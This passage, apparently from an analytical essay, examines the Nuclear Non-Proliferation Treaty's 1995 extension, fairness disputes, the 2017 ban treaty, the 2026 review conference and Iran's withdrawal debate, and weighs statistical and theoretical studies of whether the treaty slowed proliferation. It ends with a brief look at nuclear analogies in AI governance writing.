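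Many other non-nuclear states thought the possibility that the treaty would lapse was their only means of making the nuclear powers disarm. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) explains that they wanted this leverage but feared it, because most of them needed the treaty for their own security. The nuclear powers therefore had reason to doubt that these states would let it lapse.

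The nuclear powers still made some concessions. In the two weeks before the conference, Britain announced that it would withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998. Britain and France stopped asking for the planned test ban to exempt safety tests, and the UN Security Council updated its 1968 resolution on security guarantees. The timing suggests that the nuclear powers were looking for votes, though they may have planned some of these steps anyway.

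They also lobbied governments around the world, and some developing countries promised their support in return for trade favours and aid. Most non-aligned states therefore wanted a secret ballot to protect them from pressure. The Western and eastern European states wanted an open vote so that governments would have to answer for their choices. The two sides never agreed on a voting method.

Malaysia's delegate said afterwards that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. Du Preez also doubts there was a majority for making the treaty permanent, because many delegations had signed Canada's list without instructions from their capitals. Two advocacy groups counted only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional indefinite extension. But a government that signed under pressure might well have voted under pressure too, so Canada's list was probably a better guide to an open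 vote than to what governments wanted.

The Acronym Institute writes that South Africa came to support making the treaty permanent under pressure from the United States and its allies. Du Preez, who attended the meetings with Mbeki, found no evidence of this. He attributes South Africa's support to Mbeki's conviction that freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation was close to a basic human right.

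### What the members promised for permanence

On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, the conference president, had combined the extension with two other decisions that grew out of South African proposals. The members also adopted a resolution on the Middle East. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the result as a package deal. Besides the test ban and the cut-off talks, it included:

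- review conferences every five years that would look forward as well as back, with three preparatory meetings before each
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals
- support for the principle that exporters should make new nuclear supplies conditional on IAEA inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material
- a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction

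Members disagreed at once about whether permanence depended on these promises. The extension decision contains no condition, only a statement that the treaty will continue indefinitely because a majority of members supports this, so a broken promise does not end the treaty. Iran's delegate nevertheless called the outcome a "conditional indefinite extension", and Christopher Westdal of Canada described the bargain as "permanence with accountability". Malaysia's delegate complained that the nuclear powers had received "a carte blanche", and Nigeria's thought they would now feel less urgency about disarmament.

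Events since then have given both sides some support. The nuclear powers kept making commitments after the NPT became permanent, including the test ban treaty of 1996 and the disarmament pledge of 2000. But neither a test ban nor a cut-off is in force, and there is no Middle East zone. Kimball and Rydell add that many exporters ignored the inspection principle after 2005, when the United States sought to expand nuclear trade with India. India, which had never joined the treaty, so gained access to supplies that the members had meant to reserve for countries under full inspection.

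### Is it enough to beat a dangerous world?

Malaysia also objected to a treaty that might make five states legitimate nuclear powers "for eternity". The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, had defended the treaty's unequal rights in a 1985 article called "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". He argued that a world in which every state claimed an equal right to the bomb would be more dangerous for everyone. States without one could therefore reasonably accept less than equality, he thought, provided the nuclear powers kept their weapons for defence, took special care to avoid using them, and worked to reduce the risks the weapons created for other countries.

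Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, rejected this kind of defence in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", published in 1998, a few months after India's nuclear tests. If nuclear weapons made the five permanent members of the Security Council safer, he asked, why were they dangerous in Indian hands? He thought the treaty's extension in 1995 had confirmed the five as nuclear powers while they went on modernising their weapons. He measured the treaty against equal security, which India could get either from universal disarmament or from its own deterrent.

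Singh was right that the nuclear powers' position was inconsistent. But any other government could make the same argument, as Pakistan could when it tested nuclear weapons that same month. If enough governments did, the result would be the world Nye warned about. The word "apartheid" also suggests a system that people cannot refuse, but India had refused to join the treaty.

In 2013 Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, examined these complaints in "Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime", which considers how the regime shares out rights and burdens and treats the slow pace of disarmament as a central reason why many states think it unfair. Enforcement is unequal too. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research organisation in Washington, the IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea,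 Libya, Iran and Syria. But the treaty provides no way to verify that the nuclear powers are keeping their disarmament promises.

If the alternative to the treaty is dangerous, a government has a good reason to stay in it. That does not make the terms fair, because even very unequal terms can be better than the treaty's collapse.

The comparison proves even less when the states offering the terms also help make the alternative dangerous, as the nuclear powers do with their own arsenals. A person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint would rather lose the money than be shot, but that does not make the robbery legitimate.

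Much of the danger, however, comes from neighbours, and the exchange among non-nuclear states that the law professor Arthur Larson had described is equal. The treaty is therefore easier to justify as that exchange than as a bargain between non-nuclear states and the nuclear powers. Nye's conditions matter to the bargain with the nuclear powers.

Those conditions were easier to meet in the 1990s, when the two largest arsenals were shrinking. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In a UN report carried by allAfrica (2026), General Assembly president Khalilur Rahman says that more than 12,000 warheads remain worldwide and that the number will probably grow.

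### The ban treaty of 2017

On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-armed states did not take part. The treaty, which took effect in 2021, bars every member from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. This removes the NPT's inequality, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

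Supporters of the ban treaty argue that it carries out Article VI of the NPT. They regard a legal ban as one of the measures on which every party must negotiate. The American and Soviet co-chairmen had extended this duty to negotiate beyond the nuclear powers. The ban treaty's preamble also describes the NPT as the cornerstone of nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation.

In October 2018 the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT jointly declared that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons contradicted the NPT and risked undermining it. They argued that the ban ignored the security conditions that made deterrence necessary. Critics also worried that it would divide governments' efforts between two treaties and weaken inspections, because it does not require all its members to accept the IAEA's most thorough inspections.

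There has been little sign of this harm. No state has left the NPT for the ban treaty, whose members must keep at least the inspections they had already accepted. There is also no sign that the ban treaty has led to disarmament. Its supporters have a good case that they were carrying out their own duty to negotiate, though this could not fulfil the nuclear powers' duty.

The two sides also disagree about what to compare the ban with. The nuclear powers compare it with a world in which deterrence prevents major wars, while the ban's supporters expect deterrence to fail eventually. Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, who presided over the ban treaty's first review conference, said that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons for ever without ever using them "defies credibility".

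A small annual risk of nuclear use adds up. A 1 per cent chance each year would mean about a 63 per cent chance over a century, while a 0.1 per cent chance each year would mean less than 10 per cent. These annual figures are invented, and nobody can reliably tell which is closer to the truth. Deterrence might also prevent conventional wars that would kill millions.

The review conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then the treaty had 75 members, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. The members adopted a declaration against what they called the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence and urged all other states to join (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for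 it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). They took all these decisions by consensus, which was easier because no nuclear-armed states were present.

### The failed review conference of 2026

Six months earlier, the NPT's members had met in the same building for four weeks without reaching agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that there was no consensus on his eight-page draft. He did not put it forward for adoption, so no government formally blocked it.

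Viet said several parts of the draft had caused difficulty, but he singled out paragraph 15, which stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons while it is a member. The paragraph would have named Iran alone and, with the word "never", implied that the ban would still apply if Iran left the treaty.

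The two previous conferences had also failed over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them. That advice would be hard to follow on the Middle East. Kimball and Rydell note that the members had to address the region in 1995 to make the treaty permanent without a vote.

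Viet warned before the conference that the NPT might lose its credibility after another failure, and afterwards he called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the outcome a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). In Chernenko's interview *«Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия»* (2026), Andrei Belousov, the head of the Russian delegation, blamed American and Israeli actions and political disagreements. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found the members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

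These warnings are vaguer than Kennedy's. Viet was worried about the treaty's credibility, but did not forecast how many countries would build the bomb if the treaty lost that credibility. The treaty had survived earlier failures to agree on a text. Its obligations continue without such an agreement, which is one benefit of having made it permanent.

### Iran and the withdrawal clause

A member's departure would do more damage than a missing declaration. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in 2026. On 20 September 2026, Iranian member of parliament Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted an urgent proposal to leave the NPT. He argued that, after these attacks, membership brought Iran only harm, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026).

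Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, replied that Iran would not leave, on the instructions of more senior officials. He thought merely debating withdrawal could be damaging, and that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. A state that followed this advice would have to break Article II before withdrawing under Article X. But he was right that the withdrawal clause is of little use to an unprepared state.

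North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It gave notice in 1993 but suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that only one day of the notice period remained, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Iran's parliament has continued to discuss withdrawing from the treaty. Its deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said in late September that it would consider withdrawal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). In mid-November Qashqavi, a senior member, called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) suggests that the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack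 less likely for the time being.

Iran was still a member in early December 2026. Even if it had given notice in mid-November, it could not have left before mid-February 2027. But its membership reassures other governments less than it used to. According to Arete News, the IAEA has lost its continuous record of Iran's enriched uranium, Iran says war made inspections impossible, and the dispute has gone back to the Security Council.

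Other non-nuclear states can draw opposite conclusions from the attack on Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's supporters can say that treaty membership and inspections did not protect the sites. Its critics can answer that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, so a state that kept to the rules would have less to fear.

### Ending a treaty that has lasted for decades

If Iran's departure started a wider collapse, the resulting world would differ from one that had never had the treaty. In 1968 several advanced countries had not decided whether they wanted nuclear weapons, whereas most governments today have no weapons programme to resume. More than 100 states also belong to regional treaties that forbid nuclear weapons in Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, South-East Asia and Central Asia. Those treaties would still bind them if the NPT ended.

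Other parts of the system would not survive so easily. Many countries' inspection agreements with the IAEA last only as long as they belong to the NPT, so governments could lose track of their neighbours' nuclear material when they had most reason to worry about it. If the treaty collapsed, each government would also have reason to suspect that others were preparing to arm. Many countries could respond faster than in the 1960s, because they now have larger nuclear industries and more trained people. Ending the treaty might therefore be more dangerous than never having agreed to it.

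To judge whether the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, a historian needs to imagine the years after 1968 without it, whereas a government deciding whether to leave now needs to forecast what other states would do after it left. Abandoning the treaty in 2026 could be dangerous even if it made little difference in the 1970s, because governments have since built their security policies around it.

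The treaty's unequal rights have also become harder to defend as fair. In 1968 a diplomat could call them a temporary arrangement while the nuclear powers negotiated, but more than half a century has passed since then. Most current officials have also never known a time when dozens of countries seemed likely to build the bomb. If they take today's nine nuclear-armed states as their baseline, they will notice the treaty's restrictions more than any dangers it has prevented.

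## Testing whether the treaty slowed the spread

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 25 that Kennedy thought possible. The treaty may explain part of the difference, but the count alone cannot show how much. American intelligence agencies had forecast a slow spread before the treaty existed. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons is a member, but some of them never wanted the weapons and lost nothing by promising not to build them.

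### How a useless treaty could look effective

In this invented example, the treaty has no effect. Of 100 states, 80 have little interest in nuclear weapons, and each has a 2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme. The other 20 are tempted, and each has a 30 per cent chance. Uninterested states find it easy to join the treaty, so 78 of them do, but only 10 of the tempted states join.

| | Members | Non-members |
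|---|---|---|
| Uninterested states (2% chance each) | 78 | 2 |
| Tempted states (30% chance each) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected weapons programmes | 4.56 | 3.04 |
| Programmes as a share of states | 5.2% | 25.3% |

The treaty prevented no programmes, because the expected total is 7.6 with or without it. But a researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that membership had cut the risk by four-fifths. At the non-members' rate, the 88 members would have started about 22 programmes instead of four or five, so the researcher would credit the treaty with preventing almost 18. The mistake would come from a selection effect, because states sorted themselves into members and non-members partly according to how much they wanted a bomb.

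Selection can also hide a real effect. After India's test in 1974, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that had not ratified the treaty. Suppose that such pressure brings in all 20 tempted states, that membership halves their chance of starting a programme to 15 per cent, and that only 40 of the uninterested states join. Members would then start programmes at a rate of 6.3 per cent and non-members at 2 per cent, so the treaty would look harmful even though it had prevented three programmes.

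In *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Danny Bressler describes the kinds of state that researchers would need to tell apart. Some join because they never wanted a bomb. Others want one but join under pressure from allies or to get nuclear technology, and then find a secret programme too risky. In a few, one government joins willingly and a later one regrets it, but stays because leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains the second and third kinds, but in the data they look just like states with no interest in the bomb, which they have good reason to pretend to be.

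A researcher could settle the question by rerunning history without the treaty or assigning membership at random. Neither is possible, so Bressler thinks statistics may never fully answer the question.

### Two meanings of "without the treaty"

One way to judge what the treaty achieved is to compare the actual world with one that had the same alliances, sanctions and export controls but no treaty. Another is to compare it with a world in which governments had replaced the treaty with other measures. For instance, Washington might have offered more security guarantees or relied on inspection clauses in its reactor supply contracts.

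Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 states are tempted to start a nuclear weapons programme, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so under the treaty. We should then expect two programmes. If the chance without the treaty is 25 per cent, with nothing else changed, we should expect five, so the treaty prevents three. But if other tools would have brought the chance down to 15 per cent without the treaty, we should expect three, so the treaty prevents only one.

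Other tools might also have worked less well without the treaty. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty makes sanctions easier to justify because it clarifies what states may not do. If weaker sanctions had raised the chance to 35 per cent without the treaty, we would expect seven programmes, and the treaty would have prevented five.

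### Matching members with similar non-members

The best-known attempt to remove the selection effect is Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016). Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they listed, six had found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven had found mixed results or no clear relationship.

Their own method, as Bressler's CSIS essay describes it, treats each country in each year as a separate observation and works in three steps:

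1. Estimate how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given what researchers can observe about it.
2. Pair each member with a non-member that had a similar estimate and similar characteristics.
3. Compare how often the members and non-members in these pairs sought or acquired nuclear weapons.

They estimated that the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, which is more than four-fifths lower. In the invented example, the gap was almost as large even though the treaty had no effect, so the result depends on how well the matching removed selection.

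Matching would work in that example if researchers could see which states were tempted. They would compare the 10 tempted members with the 10 tempted non-members, find a 30 per cent chance in both groups, and correctly conclude that the treaty had no effect. But if only the governments themselves knew whether they were tempted, researchers might pair a tempted state with an uninterested one of similar wealth and rivalries, and some of the false effect would remain.

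Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they could not measure everything that affects whether a state wants nuclear weapons. They therefore tested how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to reverse their result, and found that it would have to be quite strong. This makes a spurious result less likely, but a leader's secret wish for a bomb could well be that strong, since it would affect both the decision to join the treaty and the decision to build a bomb.

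So few states have sought nuclear weapons that reclassifying one or two can change a statistical result. Iraq, for example, was a treaty member under inspection, and a researcher working in 1990 would probably have counted it as a treaty success. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret programme with a complete weapon design. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, also by Bressler, reports that Iraq may have been less than a year from a first test. The war stopped the programme, although the coalition's aim was to free Kuwait.

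Fuhrmann and Lupu's study supports a limited version of the first comparison, the same world minus the treaty. They estimate what would happen if one state were outside the treaty while the treaty and everyone else's membership continued. The estimate leaves out any effect on non-members. For example, if Pakistan's neighbours had all joined and this had reassured it, the treaty would have restrained Pakistan without its signature, and a comparison of members with non-members would miss this. Fuhrmann similarly argues in his review of Miller that the treaty's creation may have mattered regardless of who joined.

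Kaplow (2014) offers a reason to expect such effects. In many agreements, each state gives something up because others do the same, so members consider how well the agreement has worked when deciding whether to keep complying. Kaplow predicts that this record matters most where states depend most on one another's restraint. If that is right, one state's compliance can strengthen other members' compliance, and a violation can weaken it. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, calls the regime's success surprising because its enforcement is weak and governments usually build bombs in secret, so members often cannot tell who is complying.

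### The superpowers as enforcers

In "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a mathematical model of bargaining to combine two common accounts of the treaty. One treats it as a grand bargain that most states accept because they prefer it to a world full of nuclear powers, and the other as a cartel that the superpowers impose on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty needed both willing members and superpower coercion.

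An invented example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose a world with few nuclear states is worth 30 points to each superpower, and forcing one unwilling state to comply takes effort equal to 4 points. If 10 states are unwilling, the total effort is 40. Neither superpower would make that effort alone, but both gain if they share it and contribute 20 each. If 20 states are unwilling, each superpower's share rises to 40, which is more than the 30 it would gain, so neither will contribute. Enforcement is therefore worthwhile only if most states comply without it and the superpowers cooperate.

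Cooperation also mattered because each superpower could undo the other's efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Coe writes in his review of Miller that if the United States let its friends build bombs, the Soviet Union would let its own friends do the same. Neither would gain much military advantage, and both would lose influence over their allies. Kennedy, for example, worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with a bomb.

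To test the model, Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. The reactions fitted the model's predictions. Coe and Vaynman also write that their theory "implies that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation", which they contrast with the findings of earlier studies. That conclusion is less secure than the finding about enforcement, because the claim about how many of these states would otherwise have built bombs comes from the model rather than the data.

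The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes part of the history behind the model. He argues in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) that trouble with France and China did not turn the superpowers against the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks both sides needed to stabilise Europe and keep nuclear weapons under central control once the Soviet Union could strike American territory. If he is right, the superpowers would have had strong reasons to restrain their allies even without a treaty.

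Coe and Vaynman's work therefore supports a claim about the treaty, willing members and superpower pressure together. It does not isolate the treaty's effect, which the first comparison requires, or show how well superpower pressure would have worked without the treaty, which the second requires.

Coe and Vaynman's theory also has to explain why the treaty outlived the Soviet Union. Bressler's first essay for CSIS notes that important countries kept joining the treaty after the Cold War, and that its members chose to make it permanent. A regime may need less enforcement once it is well established. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that superpower cooperation held the regime together and that renewed competition is now eroding it. If Petrovics is right, the coming years will test the theory better than the 1990s did, when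 only one superpower remained and it wanted the treaty to last.

### The threat of American sanctions

In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller argues that the threat of sanctions has been much more effective than the record of imposed sanctions suggests, because it has stopped many governments from starting a nuclear programme. He found that sanctions ended a programme already under way in only three of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. They failed against South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, among others.

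Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 governments would like to build a bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade, aid or troops and drop the idea for fear of losing them. The other five start anyway, and one gives up after Washington imposes sanctions on all five. An observer would see sanctions fail four times out of five, but the policy as a whole would have stopped 16 of the 20.

Miller dates the change to the late 1970s. After India's test, the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards a bomb, which made the threat of losing aid more believable. Before then, a government could reasonably expect Washington to overlook an ally's programme. Taiwan and South Korea had begun theirs before these laws passed, which helps explain why American pressure could still surprise them into stopping.

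Miller compared countries before and after 1976 and found that states that depended on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The pattern was similar when he took treaty membership into account. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he had concluded that the deterrent effect of sanctions "largely accounts for" the decline in proliferation over time.

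The reviewers found the argument persuasive but questioned how much of the decline it could explain. The treaty had taken effect only six years before Miller's dividing line of 1976, and the main nuclear exporters began to coordinate their controls at about the same time as Congress acted. Both could affect the difference between the earlier and later periods. In Saunders and colleagues, Fuhrmann suggests that Miller's measure for the years after 1976 might partly reflect the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann considers adding a measure for the years after 1970, but the two periods overlap so much that it might not be possible to distinguish them in the data.

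Miller's comparison between dependent and independent states helps with this problem, because the treaty's rules did not vary with a country's trade or aid. But the dependent states were often the ones the United States protected, so they had less need of a bomb. Most of that protection began before 1976, however, so it cannot easily explain why their behaviour changed after that date. Miller provides good evidence that the threat of sanctions mattered, but weaker evidence that it mattered more than everything else that changed in the 1970s.

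His work is most useful for the second comparison, because it suggests that sanctions were a powerful tool alongside the treaty and might have achieved some of what the treaty was meant to achieve. It does not show that, without the treaty, Congress would have passed the same laws or other governments would have supported the sanctions. Sanctions may also be becoming less effective. Miller (2019) recommended steps to keep them "a viable tool of nonproliferation statecraft".

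### Exporters, allies and American leadership

Miller concentrates on governments that wanted nuclear weapons and says less about those that sold the means to make them. The historian Jayita Sarkar argues in her review that American policy looks much less successful when exporters are considered too. In the 1970s Washington struggled to stop France and West Germany from selling nuclear technology to countries such as Pakistan, South Korea and Brazil.

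Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by the behaviour of exporters. More buyers can build a bomb when suppliers compete for customers, because sensitive technology is easier to get, and fewer succeed when powerful states block such sales. Gheorghe credits the United States and the Soviet Union with blocking sales, and warns that their ability to do so may be declining. By this account, the treaty matters chiefly as a way to organise suppliers, who might also have agreed on controls among themselves, without a treaty that their customers signed.

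Alliances could reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. A country that trusts a nuclear-armed ally has less need of its own deterrent, and has something to lose if the ally objects. Francis Gavin treats security guarantees, pressure and the treaty as parts of a long American effort to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which he calls "strategies of inhibition". According to Maddux and Macdonald, he thinks there might be many more nuclear states today without that effort. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the same forum, asks whether American promises restrained West Germany and South Korea, or whether the troops stationed there did.

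Selection bias also makes it hard to measure the effect of alliances. The United States gave its firmest guarantees to countries close to powerful enemies, and those countries also had the strongest reasons to want a bomb. South Korea's attempt to build one under American protection therefore does not prove that the protection was useless, since without it South Korea might have tried earlier and refused to stop.

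In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that the NPT was only the beginning of a decades-long American effort, as Carla Montilla reports for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The United States kept adding agreements to fill the treaty's gaps and used rewards, pressure and diplomacy to get other countries to accept them. It even urged countries to join that had no interest in a bomb and no means of building one.

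This gives researchers another reason not to treat membership as a simple measure of restraint, since many members had nothing to restrain. It also makes the two comparisons hard to separate. If Gibbons is right, American effort made the treaty effective, but the treaty gave the United States a set of rules to promote. Without those rules, the United States would have had to persuade each country separately, as Rostow had once proposed.

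*The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter 2023) also credits American policy, including support for international institutions and norms, with helping to keep the spread slow. Anderson, Bell and Tretter think this policy is becoming less effective. Their account and Gavin's support a comparison with a world in which the United States had done much less to prevent proliferation by any method. That world might well have had more nuclear states than one that lacked only the NPT.

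### States that did not want a bomb or could not build one

All these explanations assume that many countries would have wanted a bomb if nobody had stopped them. John Mueller, a political scientist, disputes this in *Atomic Obsession* (2009). He argues that nuclear weapons have been of little practical use to the states that have them, and that most governments able to build them decided they were not worth the trouble. The 1985 American intelligence review that Lavoy describes reached a milder version of this conclusion about developing countries.

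Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that demand for nuclear weapons is weak where leaders rely on foreign trade and investment to stay in power, because a bomb would frighten away the partners they need. Miller makes a similar argument but puts more weight on specific threats from Washington. If weak demand is the main reason nuclear weapons spread slowly, the treaty made little difference by either comparison, because most of the states it covered would have gone without them anyway.

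But weak demand cannot be the whole explanation, because some members did want nuclear weapons. Bressler's first CSIS essay lists Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria and North Korea as members that secretly worked towards a bomb. Only North Korea succeeded, after announcing its withdrawal. All five governments either joined without intending to keep their promise or changed their minds later.

Inspectors helped expose the programmes in Iran and North Korea. They missed most of Iraq's before 1991 and largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA began looking for undeclared material as well as checking what governments reported. It also drew up a stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, which 133 countries had accepted by the time Bressler wrote.

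This is some of the best evidence that the treaty had an effect by the first comparison. Without it, a government could have built the same facilities while answering to fewer inspectors, and other states would have had less warning. But to stop a government, other states still had to act on the warning with sanctions, offers or force, and in North Korea's case they failed.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans argues that many weapons programmes fail because leaders in states with weak institutions interfere with their scientists, reward loyalty over competence and demand impossible deadlines. By his count, all seven states that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years.

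If Hymans is right, preventing a programme does not always prevent a bomb. In the earlier invented example, the treaty prevented three programmes when nothing else changed. If only three in ten programmes would have succeeded, the treaty prevented about one nuclear state. A statistical study could therefore find that the treaty had a large effect on the number of programmes, even if it had only a small effect on the number of nuclear powers.

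Hymans's evidence is harder to interpret because the record changes around 1970, when the treaty took effect. Later programmes had to hide from inspectors and buy parts in secret from several suppliers, which would slow even a well-managed team. Bad management can explain why Iraq or Libya wasted so much time and money, but export controls and inspections gave them more opportunities to waste both. North Korea still built a nuclear weapon, although it was poor and badly governed.

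### Would more nuclear states have been worse?

In 1981 Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, challenged the belief that more nuclear states would make the world more dangerous, arguing that "more may be better". He reasoned that wars often begin because governments misjudge what they can win without unacceptable losses, and that the possible losses are hard to misjudge when nuclear weapons are involved. He added that these weapons let a weak state deter a strong one without matching its army. Waltz therefore thought that a gradual spread would make major wars less likely.

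Waltz's argument affects how much it was worth to prevent states from arming, not how many would have armed without the treaty. In the invented scores near the start, a world of 20 nuclear powers was worth 0 and the treaty was worth 5. Someone who agreed with Waltz might give the world of 20 a score of 7. The treaty would then do harm, and would do more the better it worked.

Scott Sagan, Waltz's opponent in a long published debate, replied that governments do not control their weapons as well as the theory requires. Military organisations follow routines, hide their mistakes and sometimes favour attacking a rival before its force is ready. A new nuclear state may also have only a few weapons in known places, and so feel pressure in a crisis to use them before it loses them. Waltz answered that even a small chance of retaliation would deter an attacker.

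Mark Bell studied what states do after they acquire the bomb. He lists six possible changes, including aggression, expansion, greater independence from allies and greater willingness to compromise. Julia Macdonald, in the forum edited by Maddux and Macdonald, takes this as evidence that the bomb does not reliably make states cautious. But Bell's detailed case was Britain in the 1950s, and Brands points out that Bell did not show that having the bomb changed British decisions in the cases he examined.

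Macdonald also asks why the superpowers tried so hard to stop the spread of weapons that were supposed to bring peace. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a smaller country's bomb limits what a superpower can do to it. Washington and Moscow therefore had reason to oppose new nuclear states even if those states made war less likely. Gavin himself says that American policy served national interests and that any benefit to global security was a by-product.

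Waltz's argument depends on how much nuclear weapons reduce the chance of war and how likely a war is to turn nuclear. Suppose that, over 50 years, two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 20 per cent chance of a war that kills a million people. If both get nuclear weapons, the chance of war falls to 5 per cent, but one war in five turns nuclear and kills 30 million people instead of one million. The expected number of deaths rises from 200,000 to 340,000. If only one war in 20 turns nuclear, it falls from 200,000 to 122,500.

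These figures are invented, and there have been too few wars between nuclear states to replace them with reliable ones. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The war stayed limited, but Pakistan had sent its forces across the line of control even though, according to Waltz's theory, India's bomb gave it good reason not to.

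The number of possible confrontations also grows faster than the number of nuclear states. Nine states form 36 pairs, and 25 would form 300. Most of those pairs would have no dispute, so the danger would not rise in proportion to their number, but a mistake by any new nuclear state could still be catastrophic.

A government that cannot decide between Waltz and Sagan has a practical reason to prefer a slow spread. More states can still build weapons later if Waltz proves right, but if Sagan does, persuading 15 new nuclear powers to disarm would be far harder than stopping them beforehand. Only South Africa has built its own bombs and then given them all up.

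## The alternatives assumed in proposals for AI agreements

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to agree on limits before companies build systems that nobody can control, and some of them treat the NPT as a precedent. Much like the treaty's supporters in the 1960s, they compare a world with an agreement to a more dangerous world without one.

### What AI writers take from nuclear history

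Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups:

- the early years of a new technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control
- rivalry between great powers
- international institutions and agreements
- safety rules within one country, such as those for nuclear power stations

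The NPT comes up mainly in the works on rivalry and on institutions. Many writers propose an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the agency that carries out the treaty's inspections, though most of them also stress how badly the model fits. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations for AI. The sample therefore leans towards people who found the comparison useful, and the count of 43 is weak evidence of how many experts accept it.

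The failure these writers cite most pointedly is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international body to control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. They think the NPT succeeded later because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the further spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would be.

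Mutual vulnerability can only be part of the explanation, because the superpowers could already destroy each other's cities in 1965, when they were still deadlocked over NATO's planned fleet.

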